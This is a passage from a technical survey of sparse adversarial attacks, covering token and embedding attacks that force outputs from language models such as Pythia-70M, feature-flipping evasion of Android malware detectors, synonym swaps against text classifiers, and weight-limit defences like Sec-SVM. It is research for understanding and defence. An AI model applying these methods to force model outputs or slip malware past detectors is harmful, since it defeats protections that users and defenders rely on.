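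The changed vectors could be far from the output. On Pythia-70M, placing up to 100 unchanged tokens between them and the output made no visible difference. With 2,000 unchanged tokens, one vector still controlled about eight output tokens.

### Why a token controls less than a vector

Fort measured the same quantity for ordinary tokens on Pythia-70M. The attack started at the first token of a 40-token prompt, tried every token in the vocabulary there, kept the best, and moved to the next position. For a 50% success rate, it had to replace 11.7 tokens to force one output token, 16.7 to force two, and 33.4 to force four. The average multiplier was about 0.12, so the attacker needed about eight input tokens for each output token. A single vector controlled about 200 times as much output as a single token.

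Most of this gap comes from the number of choices. With a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, choosing one token takes log₂ 50,304 = 15.6 bits. A vector of 512 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, holds 8,192 bits, or about 525 times as many.

| Pythia-70M | Replacing a token | Changing a vector |
|---|---|---|
| Bits the attacker controls | 15.6 | 8,192 |
| Output tokens controlled | 0.12 | 24.2 |
| Input bits per output bit | 8.3 | 21.7 |

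If every input bit gave the attacker equal control, the vector would be 525 times as powerful as a token. The measured factor was 200 because each bit of a token controlled about 2.6 times as much output as each bit of a vector. Fort attributes this to the model having learned to respond to tokens rather than arbitrary vectors. The model may also use fewer than 16 bits of each number in the vector.

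No search could make token replacement as powerful as changing vectors, because replacing tokens produces too few distinct prompts. An attacker who replaces *a* tokens can create at most *V*ᵃ prompts, where *V* is the size of the vocabulary. If the model always picks the likeliest token, each prompt has only one continuation of length *t*, but there are *V*ᵗ possible targets. An attacker who replaces one fewer token than the target contains can therefore reach at most 1/*V* of the targets, or one in 50,304. For random targets, this means the token multiplier can't be much above 1.

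Fort's value of 0.12 is well below that limit, possibly in part because the search was greedy and never returned to an earlier position. Eight tokens is therefore only an upper bound on the number an attacker needs.

Discreteness therefore limits an attacker by leaving fewer inputs to choose from and by making good ones harder to find. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) compares suffixes of 20 tokens with suffixes of 20 free vectors on newer models, optimising each to make the model answer in German. With the free vectors, Gemma 2 2B answered 96.7% of 30 prompts in German, and Qwen3 1.7B answered 93.3%. The paper reports that the tokens did worse and attributes this to the discrete search. The result doesn't show whether the search missed better tokens or none existed.

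Fort describes the use of tokens as a powerful defence in some sense, because it gives the attacker so few options. Systems that insert vectors directly, as some do with images or retrieved documents, lack this defence. It also does little to protect a short answer. Choosing among four options takes two bits of output, so at Fort's rate of 8.3 input bits per output bit, an attacker would need 16.6 input bits, or about one token. This is a rough extrapolation, since Fort tested random text rather than exam questions, but it suggests why changing one token can sometimes alter an answer while forcing an arbitrary word takes about eight.

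### Later evidence on scaling

No published work seems to have re-tested Fort's linear law on newer or larger models. The closest later work, *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), reports that a model can reconstruct up to 1,568 tokens of text from one optimised vector, about 12 times Fort's highest multiplier. It calculates that a vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers could in theory encode about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. Fort's multipliers may therefore understate what an attacker with a better optimiser could do. The comparison is loose, because the models differ and ordinary text is easier to reproduce than random tokens.

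The choice of target matters for token attacks too. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) looks for the shortest prompt that makes a model produce a given text exactly, then divides the text's length by the prompt's. This ratio is in effect Fort's token multiplier for a single text. If eight tokens produce a 40-token quotation, the ratio is 5, compared with 0.12 for Fort's random targets. The paper counts any text with a ratio above 1 as memorised, since the model must already hold some of the information the prompt leaves out.

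Few studies vary the number of tokens an attacker controls. Howe and colleagues varied model size and the computing power spent on the attack instead. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) varied the number of tokens in small transformers that learn a linear relationship from examples in the prompt. Changing a fixed number of tokens did less harm in longer prompts, but changing a fixed share did about the same harm at any length. If large language models behaved the same way, an attacker would need to change more tokens to mislead a model reading a longer document. However, learning a linear relationship is far from processing ordinary language, and in Fort's experiment the first token's vector kept its full effect across 100 tokens of unrelated text.

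## Why are so few flips enough?

An ordinary neural network with 10,000 input features describing an Android app can miss malware after four flips, and BERT can misclassify a review of more than 200 words after about nine. General geometric bounds on the number of flips are on the order of the square root of the number of features, or 100 flips for 10,000 features, which is too loose to explain attacks that need only ten.

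Researchers have suggested more specific explanations. Many models add up evidence, so new features can outweigh the existing ones. An attacker can pick the best few flips out of thousands. Training on limited data can give weight to irrelevant features, and some models may react too strongly to single features. These explanations are compatible and account for different parts of the problem.

### Adding up the evidence

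Herzog and colleagues show that an ordinary neural network combines binary features much as the early spam filters combined words. Its first layer multiplies the input vector x by a table of weights W. Every entry of x is 0 or 1, so the multiplication only adds up the columns of W that belong to the features present:

Wx = sum of w_s over all features s in the app

For the vector (1, 0, 1, 0), the result is w₁ + w₃. Each w_s is a single number in a linear detector, but in a network it is a list of numbers, one for each unit in the first layer. Herzog and colleagues rewrote a trained network as an explicit sum of this kind, and the rewritten version gave exactly the same results as the original without retraining.

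An attacker can therefore hide malicious evidence without removing any of it. Suppose a unit raises the malware score when its total is above zero, and an app's features give it 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. If the attacker adds three features with weights of −0.6, −0.4 and −0.4, the total falls to −0.1 and the unit switches off. Herzog and colleagues call this cancellation. In accumulation, the attacker leaves that unit alone and raises the total of another unit that lowers the malware score. Ten added features that each contribute 0.2 raise that total by 2, which may outweigh the malicious evidence.

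Both effects appear in real detectors. In DeepDrebin, a network with two layers of 200 units, a typical malware unit was active in 28% of apps before a white-box attack and 13% after it. For units that count towards "harmless", the share rose from 18% to 29%. In another network, TIF, the malware units became slightly more active under attack, but the share for harmless units rose from 38% to 51%. All 128 previously detected malicious apps got through, so accumulation can apparently be enough by itself.

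If summation were the whole explanation, a model that did not sum its features should be hard to evade. Herzog and colleagues tested this by keeping only the largest value that any feature gives each unit, so adding a feature can never lower a unit's value. The two models below encode features the same way and differ only in how they combine them.

| How the attacker chooses code to add | Sum | Largest value |
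|---|---|---|
| At random | 91.9% | 46.9% |
| At random, from code that adds a feature the model reads | 98.3% | 54.1% |
| At random, keeping only code that lowers the score | 98.1% | 71.0% |
| Best available code at each step (white-box) | 100.0% | 96.5% |

The figures are attack success rates, averaged over time. Removing the sum roughly halved the success of random additions but barely affected the white-box attack, because the attacker could still raise the harmless units, which the model's final layer counted against the malware score. Herzog and colleagues' own defence, MalSets, prevents this. The benefit also depended on the encoding. With one-hot features, taking the largest value raised the success rate of one query-based attack from 61.1% to 76.2%.

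Results on decision trees support the same conclusion. The white-box attack evaded a random forest and a boosted tree ensemble every time, even though these models do not add up a vector for each feature. They do still combine evidence later, when they add up the outputs of their trees.

These attacks could insert up to 100 fragments of code from benign apps, and a single fragment can add several features. The experiment therefore better explains how a lot of harmless code hides malware than why four flips are enough.

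### Choosing the best of many flips

A simple model shows how much an attacker gains by choosing. Suppose a linear detector has 10,000 features that an app lacks, and their weights follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Ten features added at random change the score by a total with standard deviation

0.1 × √10 ≈ 0.3

and they are as likely to raise the score as to lower it. The ten most negative weights come from the lowest 0.1% of the distribution, where the average is about −0.34. Adding those ten features lowers the score by about 3.4. If the app starts with a score of 3, the chosen flips hide it, while ten random flips have practically no chance. A random change would typically be as large as 3.4 only after more than 1,100 flips, and half the time it would go in the wrong direction.

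The advantage grows slowly with the number of features available.

| Features available | Typical effect of ten random flips | Effect of the ten best flips |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 4.5 |

A detector with a million features is thus only moderately easier to fool than one with 10,000, if their weights have the same spread. In practice, the spread often differs. A detector trained on fewer features may give each one more weight, and Grosse and colleagues gave this as the reason their smaller networks were easier to fool.

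Chosen changes also harm text classifiers much more than random ones do. In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) attacked several classifiers by replacing about 10% of the words. A recurrent network's accuracy on Yelp reviews fell from 94.7% to 33.2%, while random changes left it at 94.5%. A naive Bayes spam filter's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 15.1%, while random changes did not reduce it.

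Random additions work much better against malware detectors. Code fragments chosen at random evaded DeepDrebin 49.5% of the time, compared with 100% for the white-box attack. This is probably because the fragments come from benign apps, so their features tend to have negative weights. If the average weight is −0.02 instead of 0, ten random additions lower the score by 0.2 on average, and 500 lower it by 10. Summation can therefore explain why large random attacks succeed, but small attacks still depend on which features are chosen.

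Real weights may also be more uneven than a normal distribution, which would help the attacker further. If every weight in the example lay between −0.1 and 0.1, ten flips could lower the score by at most 1. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, tested whether detectors that rely on many features more evenly are harder to fool. They measured each feature's relevance to a decision by multiplying its value by the gradient of the score. One measure of evenness is then

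average size of the relevance values / largest relevance value

which is 1 if every feature matters equally. For one malicious app, this measure was 26% for a nonlinear detector and 53% for Sec-SVM, the linear detector with limits on its weights. The attacker had to add 31 features to evade the nonlinear detector and 39 to evade Sec-SVM. Across five kinds of detector, Melis and colleagues found a strong connection between evenness and robustness.

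How evenly a detector spreads relevance over an app's features is only indirectly linked to the success of an attacker who adds features. An absent feature has a value of 0 and so a relevance of 0, which means the measure leaves out the features the attacker would add. It can predict the attacker's success only if a detector that spreads its weight evenly over present features also does so over absent ones.

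### Features that matter by accident

The random-weights example doesn't explain why a useless feature would have any weight. Kuleshov and colleagues attribute such weights to the limited size of the training set. For example, "definitely" may by chance occur more often in the positive training reviews than in the negative ones, even if people generally use it equally often in both. A classifier trained on those reviews will treat the word as a sign of a positive opinion. If "certainly" has no such imbalance, replacing it with "definitely" pushes the prediction towards positive without changing the meaning.

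Their model makes this precise for two classes of text. Words come independently from a fixed distribution for each class, and most words are uninformative, meaning that they have the same true probability p in both classes. A naive Bayes classifier gives each word a weight equal to the logarithm of the ratio of its observed frequencies in the two classes. For an uninformative word, this weight should be 0, but in a finite sample it is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance

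σ² = (1/D₀ + 1/D₁) × (1/p − 1)

where D₀ and D₁ are the total numbers of words in the training texts of each class.

Suppose each class has a million words of training text, and 20,000 uninformative words each make up one word in 100,000. Each should appear about ten times per class, so σ is 0.45. About 440 of them (2%) will have a weight above 0.9 by chance. With 100 times as much text, σ falls to 0.045 and we would expect none.

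An uninformative word that appears about 200 times in each class has σ = 0.1, the same spread as in the random-weights example. All the weights in that example could therefore be due to chance, and the attacker would gain just as much by choosing among them.

The result on synonym swaps gives the probability that an attacker can change the prediction with T swaps. It assumes that a text has L words, that at most a share r of them are informative, and that each informative word adds at most η to the score of the correct class. The attacker must then overcome a total of at most rLη, so it's enough if each of the T swaps contributes rLη/T. Each uninformative word has S synonyms, which are also uninformative. The probability that all S synonyms of a word fall short is

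φ = [Φ(rLη / (√2 × T × σ))]^S

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The factor √2 appears because a swap removes one accidental weight and adds another. The attack succeeds if at least T of the (1 − r)L uninformative words have a good enough synonym, which has the probability

P(at least T successes in (1 − r)L trials, each with probability 1 − φ)

For example, a 100-word text might have ten informative words that each add 0.3, so the attacker has to overcome a total of 3. Two swaps would then need to contribute 1.5 each. With σ = 0.45 and five synonyms per word, only about 4% of uninformative words have a synonym that good, but the text has 90 uninformative words, and the formula gives a 91% chance that at least two of them do. The chance that a single swap is enough is only 0.05%.

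The result proves that, under these assumptions, a few swaps can change the prediction even if no replaced word carries real information, but not that real attacks work this way. In naive Bayes, an accidental weight affects the score by construction, but Kuleshov and colleagues have to assume that it does so in a neural network. They also treat the swaps available for one word as independent, although they all remove the same original word. Correcting for this lowers the 91% to about 84%.

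Some of their experiments suggest that accidents are only part of the explanation. Classifiers trained on the same reviews should have learned many of the same accidents, so an attack on one should work on the others. Yet the changes that fooled naive Bayes on Yelp reduced the recurrent network's accuracy by only 14 percentage points, compared with 62 points for changes designed for that network. This evidence is not conclusive, because an attack that barely crosses one model's decision boundary can fail to cross another's even if both learned the same accidents.

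Their experiment on genes is harder to explain by chance patterns in the training data. The classifiers had to distinguish real mouse gene sequences from altered copies, and the attacker could make only substitutions that leave the protein unchanged. Naive Bayes fell from 88.5% to 8.7% accuracy after the attack changed about 5% of the letters. DNA has four letters, which form 64 three-letter codons, and the training set had 100,000 sequences. With that much data, chance alone should have given individual codons almost no weight. The classifier more likely relied on genuine differences in how often codons occur, which an attacker can change without affecting the protein. A model that uses long combinations of letters could still learn chance patterns in those combinations.

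### How sensitive must a classifier be?

*Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* starts from the shape of the classifier's output. Let f be the score for the wrong class that the attacker wants, and let E be the change in f that the gradient predicts for a set of k flipped coordinates. The paper requires that f be differentiable and that, for inputs within reach of the attack,

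−Mk/2 ≤ f(x′) − f(x) − E ≤ −mk/2

The constant M limits how far the true effect can fall short of the prediction, and m limits how far it can exceed the prediction. The condition covers many neural networks because m may be negative, but it does not cover decision trees.

Suppose the gradient predicts that each of five flips will add 0.2, for a total of 1. If M is 0.1 and m is −0.1, the true gain must lie between 0.75 and 1.25, so a wrong class that needed only 0.5 more would certainly win. Few flips are therefore enough when the gradient is large compared with the gap they must close and the output doesn't curve much.

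The paper uses this condition only for its guarantee on greedy search. That guarantee doesn't explain why the best attack needs so few flips. For example, a linear detector whose weights are all 0.001 in size satisfies the condition perfectly, but ten flips can change its score by at most 0.01.

The paper's experiments show the same distinction. They tested attacks on two recurrent networks, one that predicted the next step of a computer intrusion and one that predicted heart failure from medical records. Restricting the networks to positive parameters strengthens the greedy guarantee, but a slow, thorough search needed an average of 1.00 changes on both tasks with or without the restriction. A faster search guided by gradients did improve with the restriction, from 2.12 changes to 1.01 on the intrusion data and from 2.06 to 1.64 on the medical records. Short attacks therefore existed without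 the restriction, which seems to have made them easier to find.

The attacker could choose from about 22,000 possible single changes to an intrusion record and 826,000 to a medical one. The number of options alone may not explain why one change was enough, because in the random-weights example the best single flip among 10,000 moves the score by only about 0.4. Either some changes to these records had unusually large effects, or the records were already close to the decision boundary.

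The paper also compared the attributes most useful for attacks with those that had the largest average effect on the output. Of 12 attributes chosen for attacks on many records, eight were in the half with the larger average effects, little more than the six expected by chance. Five were in the top 12%, where chance would put only one or two. This somewhat supports the idea that attacks exploit unusually sensitive attributes, but 12 is a small sample.

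### Experiments that could separate the explanations

A useful experiment would change one possible cause and keep the same attack, as Herzog and colleagues did by replacing the sum.

| Possible cause | Experiment | Expected result if the cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| Choice among many features | Let the attacker use only a random 1% of the available features, without retraining the model | The best ten flips have about half the effect (1.7 instead of 3.4 in the example) |
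| Accidents of training | Train the same model on two separate samples from the same source | Changes chosen for one model work poorly on the other |
| High sensitivity | Before attacking, compare the largest gradient effects with the gap to the decision boundary | The comparison predicts which inputs need the fewest flips |

The test of choice doesn't retrain the model, because retraining could give the remaining features more weight. The test of accidents needs a control, because two models can differ for reasons unrelated to their data, such as random starting weights. The control could be a third model trained on the first sample from different starting weights. If attacks transfer well between models that share a sample but poorly between models that don't, accidents in the data are probably responsible.

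A simpler test, which needs no new models, is to list the features that successful attacks add most often and count them in malware and benign apps that were not in the training data but come from the same period. Features with accidental weights should be about equally common in both groups. If the listed features are still much more common in benign apps, the detector learned a real pattern, and more training data of the same kind would not remove the weakness.

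## What do sparse attacks on images predict for discrete inputs?

A sparse attack on an image changes only a few pixels, by any amount. It is the closest image equivalent of a feature-flipping attack, and the results suggest four predictions about discrete inputs. These predictions hold up best for malware, and the evidence for tables and text is thinner. The number of changes that fools an image classifier is a poor guide to the number of flips needed to fool another model.

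### Results on images

*σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2025) describes an image attack that closely resembles sigma-binary. Sigma-zero uses the same smooth approximation and the same kind of moving cutoff, but it does not need to convert the result into whole flips, because pixels can take intermediate values.

Cinà and colleagues tested σ-zero on CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The 2024 preprint of *σ-zero* gives results for more models, including an undefended one for CIFAR-10. In the table, "dense attacks" limit the L2 or L∞ norm and usually change many values slightly.

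| Model | Values in the input | Median values changed | Misclassified within 24 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 3,072 | 5 | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on dense attacks (seven models) | 3,072 | 10 to 15 | 74% to 81% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L1 attacks (two models) | 3,072 | 20 and 32 | 55% and 39% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 150,528 | 5 | 82.6% |

These counts refer to single colour values, of which each pixel has three. An image that the model already misclassifies counts as needing zero changes. The preprint lists the undefended ImageNet model as 76.5% accurate, so nearly a quarter of the images count as zero. The median of 5 therefore means that five changes were enough for only about 35% of the images the model had classified correctly. For the undefended CIFAR-10 model, which is 94.8% accurate, the median number of changes was enough for about 47% of the correctly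 classified images.

### Four predictions

None of the studies of discrete inputs were designed to test these predictions, so the verdicts below are inferences from their results. "Untested" means no experiment discussed so far includes the necessary comparison.

| Prediction from images | Malware | Tables | Text classifiers | Large language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended models fail after changes to a tiny share of the input | Supported | Partly supported | Partly supported | Partly supported |
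| Robustness to small dense changes does not carry over to sparse ones | Untested | Partly supported | Untested | Untested |
| Stronger sparse searches defeat defences that weaker ones had failed to break | Supported | Partly supported | Untested | Untested |
| Sparse changes hide evidence for the true class or add evidence for another | Partly supported | Untested | Untested | Untested |

### A small number or a small share?

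Five changes are 0.16% of the values in a CIFAR-10 image and 0.003% of those in an ImageNet image. Malware fits this pattern, as the median attack on an ordinary network flipped four of 10,000 features, or 0.04%. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also report that 20 flips (0.2%) were enough to get every sample past the four defences that only add a second detector.

Tables fit this pattern less well. Changing two to four of a row's 10 to 13 fields alters roughly 20% to 30% of the row, and any attack on a ten-field row must change at least 10% of it. Texts fall in between, with changes ranging from one word in an eight-word sentence to about ten words in an 885-word article.

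The share of the input that an attack changes also depends on how the input is encoded. With a 50,000-word vocabulary, an eight-word sentence in one-hot form has 400,000 coordinates. Replacing one word changes 12.5% of the words but only two of the coordinates, or 0.0005%.

A better prediction is that the number of changes grows much more slowly than the input. An ImageNet image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, yet the median for the undefended models is 5 on both. The models differ, and the images that count as zero lower the ImageNet median, but a second attack shows a similar pattern. Lin, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*, report averages of 44 changes on CIFAR-10 and 57 on ImageNet when the attack had to fool the model every time. (They call these pixels, but their percentages match a count of colour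 values.)

The same is true of text, where the count rose from one to ten while the length rose about 110-fold. The verdict for text is still only "partly supported" because most of those attacks used loose rules about synonyms. Under strict rules, attacks on undefended BERT classifiers succeeded only 5% to 15% of the time.

### From small dense changes to a few large ones

On CIFAR-10, training on dense attacks roughly doubled or tripled the number of changes an attacker needed to make. Training on L1 attacks, which favour fewer and larger changes, raised that number much more.

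The reason may be the size of each change. A typical dense budget of 8/255 lets each of the 3,072 values move by about 0.03, for a total of up to 96. Moving five values by 1 each adds up to only 5, but each of them moves 32 times as far as any value did in training, so the model was not trained on changes that large.

On ImageNet, among images that each model classified correctly, 24 changes fooled the undefended model about 77% of the time and one trained on dense attacks about 63% of the time. These are rough estimates, because the listed accuracies do not quite match the images tested. The defended model has a lower median, 3 against 5, but this does not show that the training was harmful. The model is only 62.6% accurate, so more of its images count as zero. Two other defended models have medians of 0, which requires them to have been wrong on about half the images, although the preprint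 lists them as 56% and 64% accurate.

The prediction cannot be tested directly on malware, because a yes/no feature cannot change slightly. The earlier example of a score that ignores a feature until its value passes 0.5 shows that robustness can fail to carry over, but not how often it does in trained detectors.

A test on tabular data comes closer. The CatBoost model of network traffic resisted ZOO but not A2PM, which probably switched a category in most cases. The image results would lead us to expect this. However, ZOO's gradient estimates are a poor guide for attacking decision trees, so its failure is weak evidence that the model was robust to small changes.

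In text, the equivalent of a small dense change is a slight shift in every word's embedding. A model that withstands any shift up to distance r is protected only against replacement words whose embeddings lie within r of the original. Even synonyms can lie far apart, so such a model could still fail after one replacement, although this is a geometric argument and not an experimental result.

### When a better search breaks a defence

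On one CIFAR-10 model trained on L1 attacks, an earlier minimum-norm attack needed a median of 52 changes and sigma-zero needed 32. On a defended ImageNet model, the medians were 58 and 23. Details of the search can make an even larger difference. When Cinà and colleagues held sigma-zero's cutoff constant and stopped rescaling the gradient at each step, the median for one model rose from 32 to 505. A researcher using only this weaker version would have overestimated that model's robustness about 16-fold.

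Sigma-zero is no longer the strongest attack when the budget limits the number of pixels changed. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), sigma-zero and another attack left 1.8 to 5.8 times as many CIFAR-10 images correctly classified as a combination of three other attacks did. Cinà and colleagues had found sigma-zero stronger than each of those three attacks in 17 of 18 comparisons. Counting pixels instead of individual colour values may explain part of the disagreement. An attack that changes 12 colour values uses 12 pixels of the budget if it changes only the red value of each pixel, but four if it changes all three colours. The newer tests also gave the combined attacks up to 10,000 steps, compared with 1,000 or 2,000 in the main tests of sigma-zero.

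The newer paper also tested two models trained with sPGD, a sparse attack that follows gradients. These models classified 75% to 84% of images correctly under sPGD, but only 35% to 61% under Sparse-RS, which tries random pixels without using gradients. The gradient had become misleading, since its estimates of how much changing a new pixel would help the attack were negatively correlated with the true effects.

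The reason applies to flips as well. If λ limits how fast the gradient can change and a pixel has C colour channels, the paper proves that

error in the predicted effect of changing one pixel ≤ λC/2

A binary flip has size 1, so the same argument limits the error in the gradient's prediction to λ/2. If λ is 2 and the gradient predicts that a flip will lower a detector's score by 0.8, the score could fall by as much as 1.8 or rise by as much as 0.2, so the flip might hurt the attacker.

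An attacker can guard against this by measuring the true loss after each change and keeping only changes that help. In the paper's example, 50 of 1,024 pixels are useful, and the attacker may change 20 pixels, at least ten of which must be useful for the attack to succeed. If the gradient carries no information and the attacker accepts every step, at most about one attempt in 70 million succeeds. An attacker who swaps pixels at random but keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps. The calculation assumes that useful pixels contribute independently but uses nothing else about images, so it would hold equally for 50 useful features out of 1,024.

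The clearest support comes from malware, where sigma-binary defeated PAD-SMA after 15 earlier attacks had mostly failed. Much of the improvement came from tuning and better rounding, but these also improve the search.

On tabular data, an attack combining gradients with genetic search broke botnet detectors that had completely resisted a gradient-only attack. The verdict is "partly supported" because the combined attack limited L2 distance, not the number of changed fields. CaFA, which does try to change few fields, succeeded far more often than earlier work on constrained attacks had suggested was possible.

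The available comparison for text used undefended models. Under strict synonym rules, a much longer genetic search did barely better than greedy search, which suggests that a better search gains little when few synonyms are allowed. The comparison doesn't show whether a better search would break a defended text classifier.

### Hiding evidence and adding it

Lin and colleagues divide sparse changes into "obscuring noise", which covers features the classifier needs to recognise the true class, and "leading noise", which adds features of the wrong class. In their main example, a classifier mistakes a candle for toilet tissue. Some of the changed pixels cover the wick, and others lie within a shape like a roll of tissue.

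The evidence is two examples, this one and a canoe that another model labels as a wing. Lin and colleagues compared heat maps of the image regions that most influenced each prediction, before and after the attack. They did not measure how much each kind of noise contributed, so one kind may have caused nearly all of the effect.

They also claim to be the first to explain adversarial changes this way, but Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, had already measured a similar division. They split each attacked image into squares of 13 by 13 pixels, restored one square at a time, and recorded two effects:

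h = rise in the true class's score when the square is restored

p = fall in the wrong class's score when the square is restored

If p is more than twice h, as when h = 0.4 and p = 1.6, the changes in that square mainly add evidence for the wrong class. If h is more than twice p, they mainly hide evidence for the true class. Otherwise they do both. When an attack made a model label a Japanese spaniel as a bullfrog, the changes that hid evidence lay on the dog's face. The attacks in this study did not limit the number of changed pixels, so the proportions could differ for sparse attacks.

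Part of the prediction is true by definition. A classifier's output changes when another class scores higher than the true one, so every successful attack must lower the true class's score, raise another's, or do both. The interesting claim is that some changes to the input lower the true class's score while others raise another class's.

For a malware detector with a single score, even that distinction disappears, because making an app look less malicious is the same as making it look more harmless. We can still ask whether the attacker removed evidence or added it. In an additive attack, every malicious feature stays in the vector, so the attacker can only add evidence, not cover it up the way the changed pixels covered the wick.

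Inside a neural network, however, added features can still hide malicious ones. Herzog and colleagues' cancellation does this when the added features switch off a unit that responds to malicious features, while accumulation is closer to leading noise. Both occurred in DeepDrebin, but accumulation alone was apparently enough in TIF. Equating these processes with Lin and colleagues' categories is an inference, and it supports the prediction only for the inside of the network.

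Replacing a word or switching a category removes one piece of evidence and adds another. In text, researchers could separate the two effects by comparing replacement with deletion. In the made-up example for TextFooler, deleting "dull" lowered the score for "negative" from 0.90 to 0.65, while replacing it with "slow" lowered the score to 0.68. The whole drop came from removing "dull", and adding "slow", which is slightly negative, raised the score by 0.03. TextFooler already calculates both scores for the words it attacks, so making this comparison on real reviews would take little extra work.

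### Where the comparison with pixels breaks down

An attacker has more choice when changing a pixel than when changing a binary feature, which can only be flipped. With 256 levels in each of three colour channels, a pixel can take about 16.8 million values, including extreme ones that rarely occur in photographs.

| Input | Places to change | Other values at each place | Possible single changes |
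|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 image | 1,024 pixels | 16,777,215 | About 17 billion |
| Android feature vector | 10,000 features | 1 | 10,000 |
| 20-word text, any token allowed | 20 tokens | 49,999 | 999,980 |
| 20-word text, eight synonyms per word | 20 words | 8 | 160 |

Feasibility rules, such as the additive rule for malware, further reduce the number of possible changes to discrete inputs. When a pixel attack fails, it has probably missed a solution among billions of options, but an attack limited to 160 replacements may fail because no solution exists.

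Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar colours, so a defender could look for pixels that stand out, such as a bright dot in a dark area. The order of the features in a malware vector is arbitrary, so neighbouring features need not be similar. Features do depend on one another, as when a system call requires a permission, but a defender has to learn these relations from data or write them down. Neighbouring words are related too, but grammar and meaning connect them in more complicated ways than similarity of colour.

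For these reasons, neither raw counts nor percentages are comparable across domains. An attack changed an average of 2.1 of the ten fields in the phishing data and a median of five of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet image. The phishing model therefore looks less than half as robust as the image model by count, but about 6,000 times as robust by percentage. It is fairer to compare two models of the same data, under the same attack and the same rules about which changes are possible.

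### Direct evidence and analogy for language models

Only the prediction about small changes has direct evidence from large language models. Changing one token in a prompt of 100 to 146 tokens (about 1%) sometimes made a model write insecure code. But the number of tokens an attacker must change depends heavily on the goal. Forcing Pythia-70M to produce one random token required changing about eight tokens.

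This difference is smaller in image attacks. Lin and colleagues needed an average of 57 changes to make an ImageNet model give any wrong answer, and 136 to make it output the class to which it had assigned the lowest probability. We expect a wider gap for language models because they can produce far more outputs than a classifier has classes, but the two experiments are too different for us to estimate how much wider.

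The other three predictions rest on analogy. Fort's comparison of vectors and tokens shows that continuous changes give an attacker more control than discrete ones, but it does not test whether a model that resists small changes to every vector also resists a few replaced tokens. The experiments on language models discussed so far also do not compare weak and strong token searches against the same defence.

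An attacker who adds tokens to the end of a prompt is like one who adds features to malware, since every original word stays in place. The added tokens could still hide evidence indirectly. Each time a transformer combines information from earlier tokens, it uses weights that sum to 1, so if the added tokens receive 60% of the weight, the original prompt gets only 40%. This would resemble cancellation in a malware detector, but it is an inference from how transformers work, and none of these experiments measured it.

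## Does training make a model need more flips?

Training can increase the number of flips an attacker needs. In Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's tests, training malware detectors on attacked samples raised the median number of flips from four to between 10 and 30. But the retrained detectors also flagged more harmless apps, and other experiments suggest that much of the protection disappears when an attacker gains new ways to change the input.

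### Spreading the weight

In a linear detector, the largest weight limits how much any flip can do. If no weight is larger in size than w_max, then k flips can lower the score by at most k × w_max. If the detector flags every app that scores 0 or higher, hiding an app with score s requires

k > s / w_max

Suppose an app scores 3.0 and no weight exceeds 0.25 in size. Twelve flips can at best lower the score to exactly 0, which still counts as malicious, so the attacker needs at least 13. Without the limit on weights, adding a single absent feature with a weight of −3.1 would be enough.

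The limit also applies to the features that give the app its score. Leaving aside the constant, an app needs at least 12 malicious features to score 3.0. An app with only four can score at most 1.0, so five flips might hide it.

*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) uses a result from robust optimisation to match training methods to attackers. It studies support vector machines (SVMs), linear classifiers that try to separate two classes by a wide margin. SVM training minimises classification errors plus a penalty on the size of the weights. Under mild conditions, this is equivalent to training against the worst possible changes to the data within a total limit, and the penalty determines how those changes are measured. The standard penalty, on the L2 norm of the weights, corresponds to changes measured by L2 distance,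 while a penalty on the largest weight corresponds to L1 distance, which equals the number of flips on binary vectors. Penalising the largest weight is therefore the best defence against an attacker limited by the number of features they change.

This conflicts with another common aim, which is to use as few features as possible. A detector with many zero weights needs less memory and time on a phone, and its decisions are easier to explain. A penalty on the sum of the weights' sizes tends to produce such detectors, while a penalty on the largest weight tends to make all weights similar in size. Demontis and colleagues propose a compromise, the octagonal penalty:

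(1 − ρ) × (sum of the sizes of the weights) + ρ × (size of the largest weight)

Suppose two detectors classify the training data equally well, so that training prefers the one with the lower penalty.

| Weights | Largest weight | Sum of sizes | Octagonal, ρ = 0.4 | Octagonal, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

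Raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the preferred detector from the one that uses a single feature to the one that spreads its weight across several features.

Demontis and colleagues compared the penalties on a spam filter with 200 word features and a detector of malicious PDF files with 114 keyword counts. Penalising the largest weight made the classifiers most robust as the number of changes grew, while the octagonal penalty gave reasonable robustness with far fewer features. On handwritten digits, the standard SVM did better against attacks that change many pixels slightly, so the best penalty depends on the attack.

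### Sec-SVM

Sec-SVM, the linear malware detector from the 2025 competition, sets a hard limit on the weights instead of penalising the largest. As Melis and colleagues describe it, training solves

minimise ½(w₁² + … + w_d²) + C × sum of max(0, 1 − yᵢ s(xᵢ)) over the training apps

subject to lower limit ≤ w_j ≤ upper limit for every feature j

Here s(xᵢ) is the app's score, yᵢ is +1 for malware and −1 for harmless apps, and C is the weight on classification errors. The limits can differ between features, so a defender could set tighter ones for features that are easy to add.

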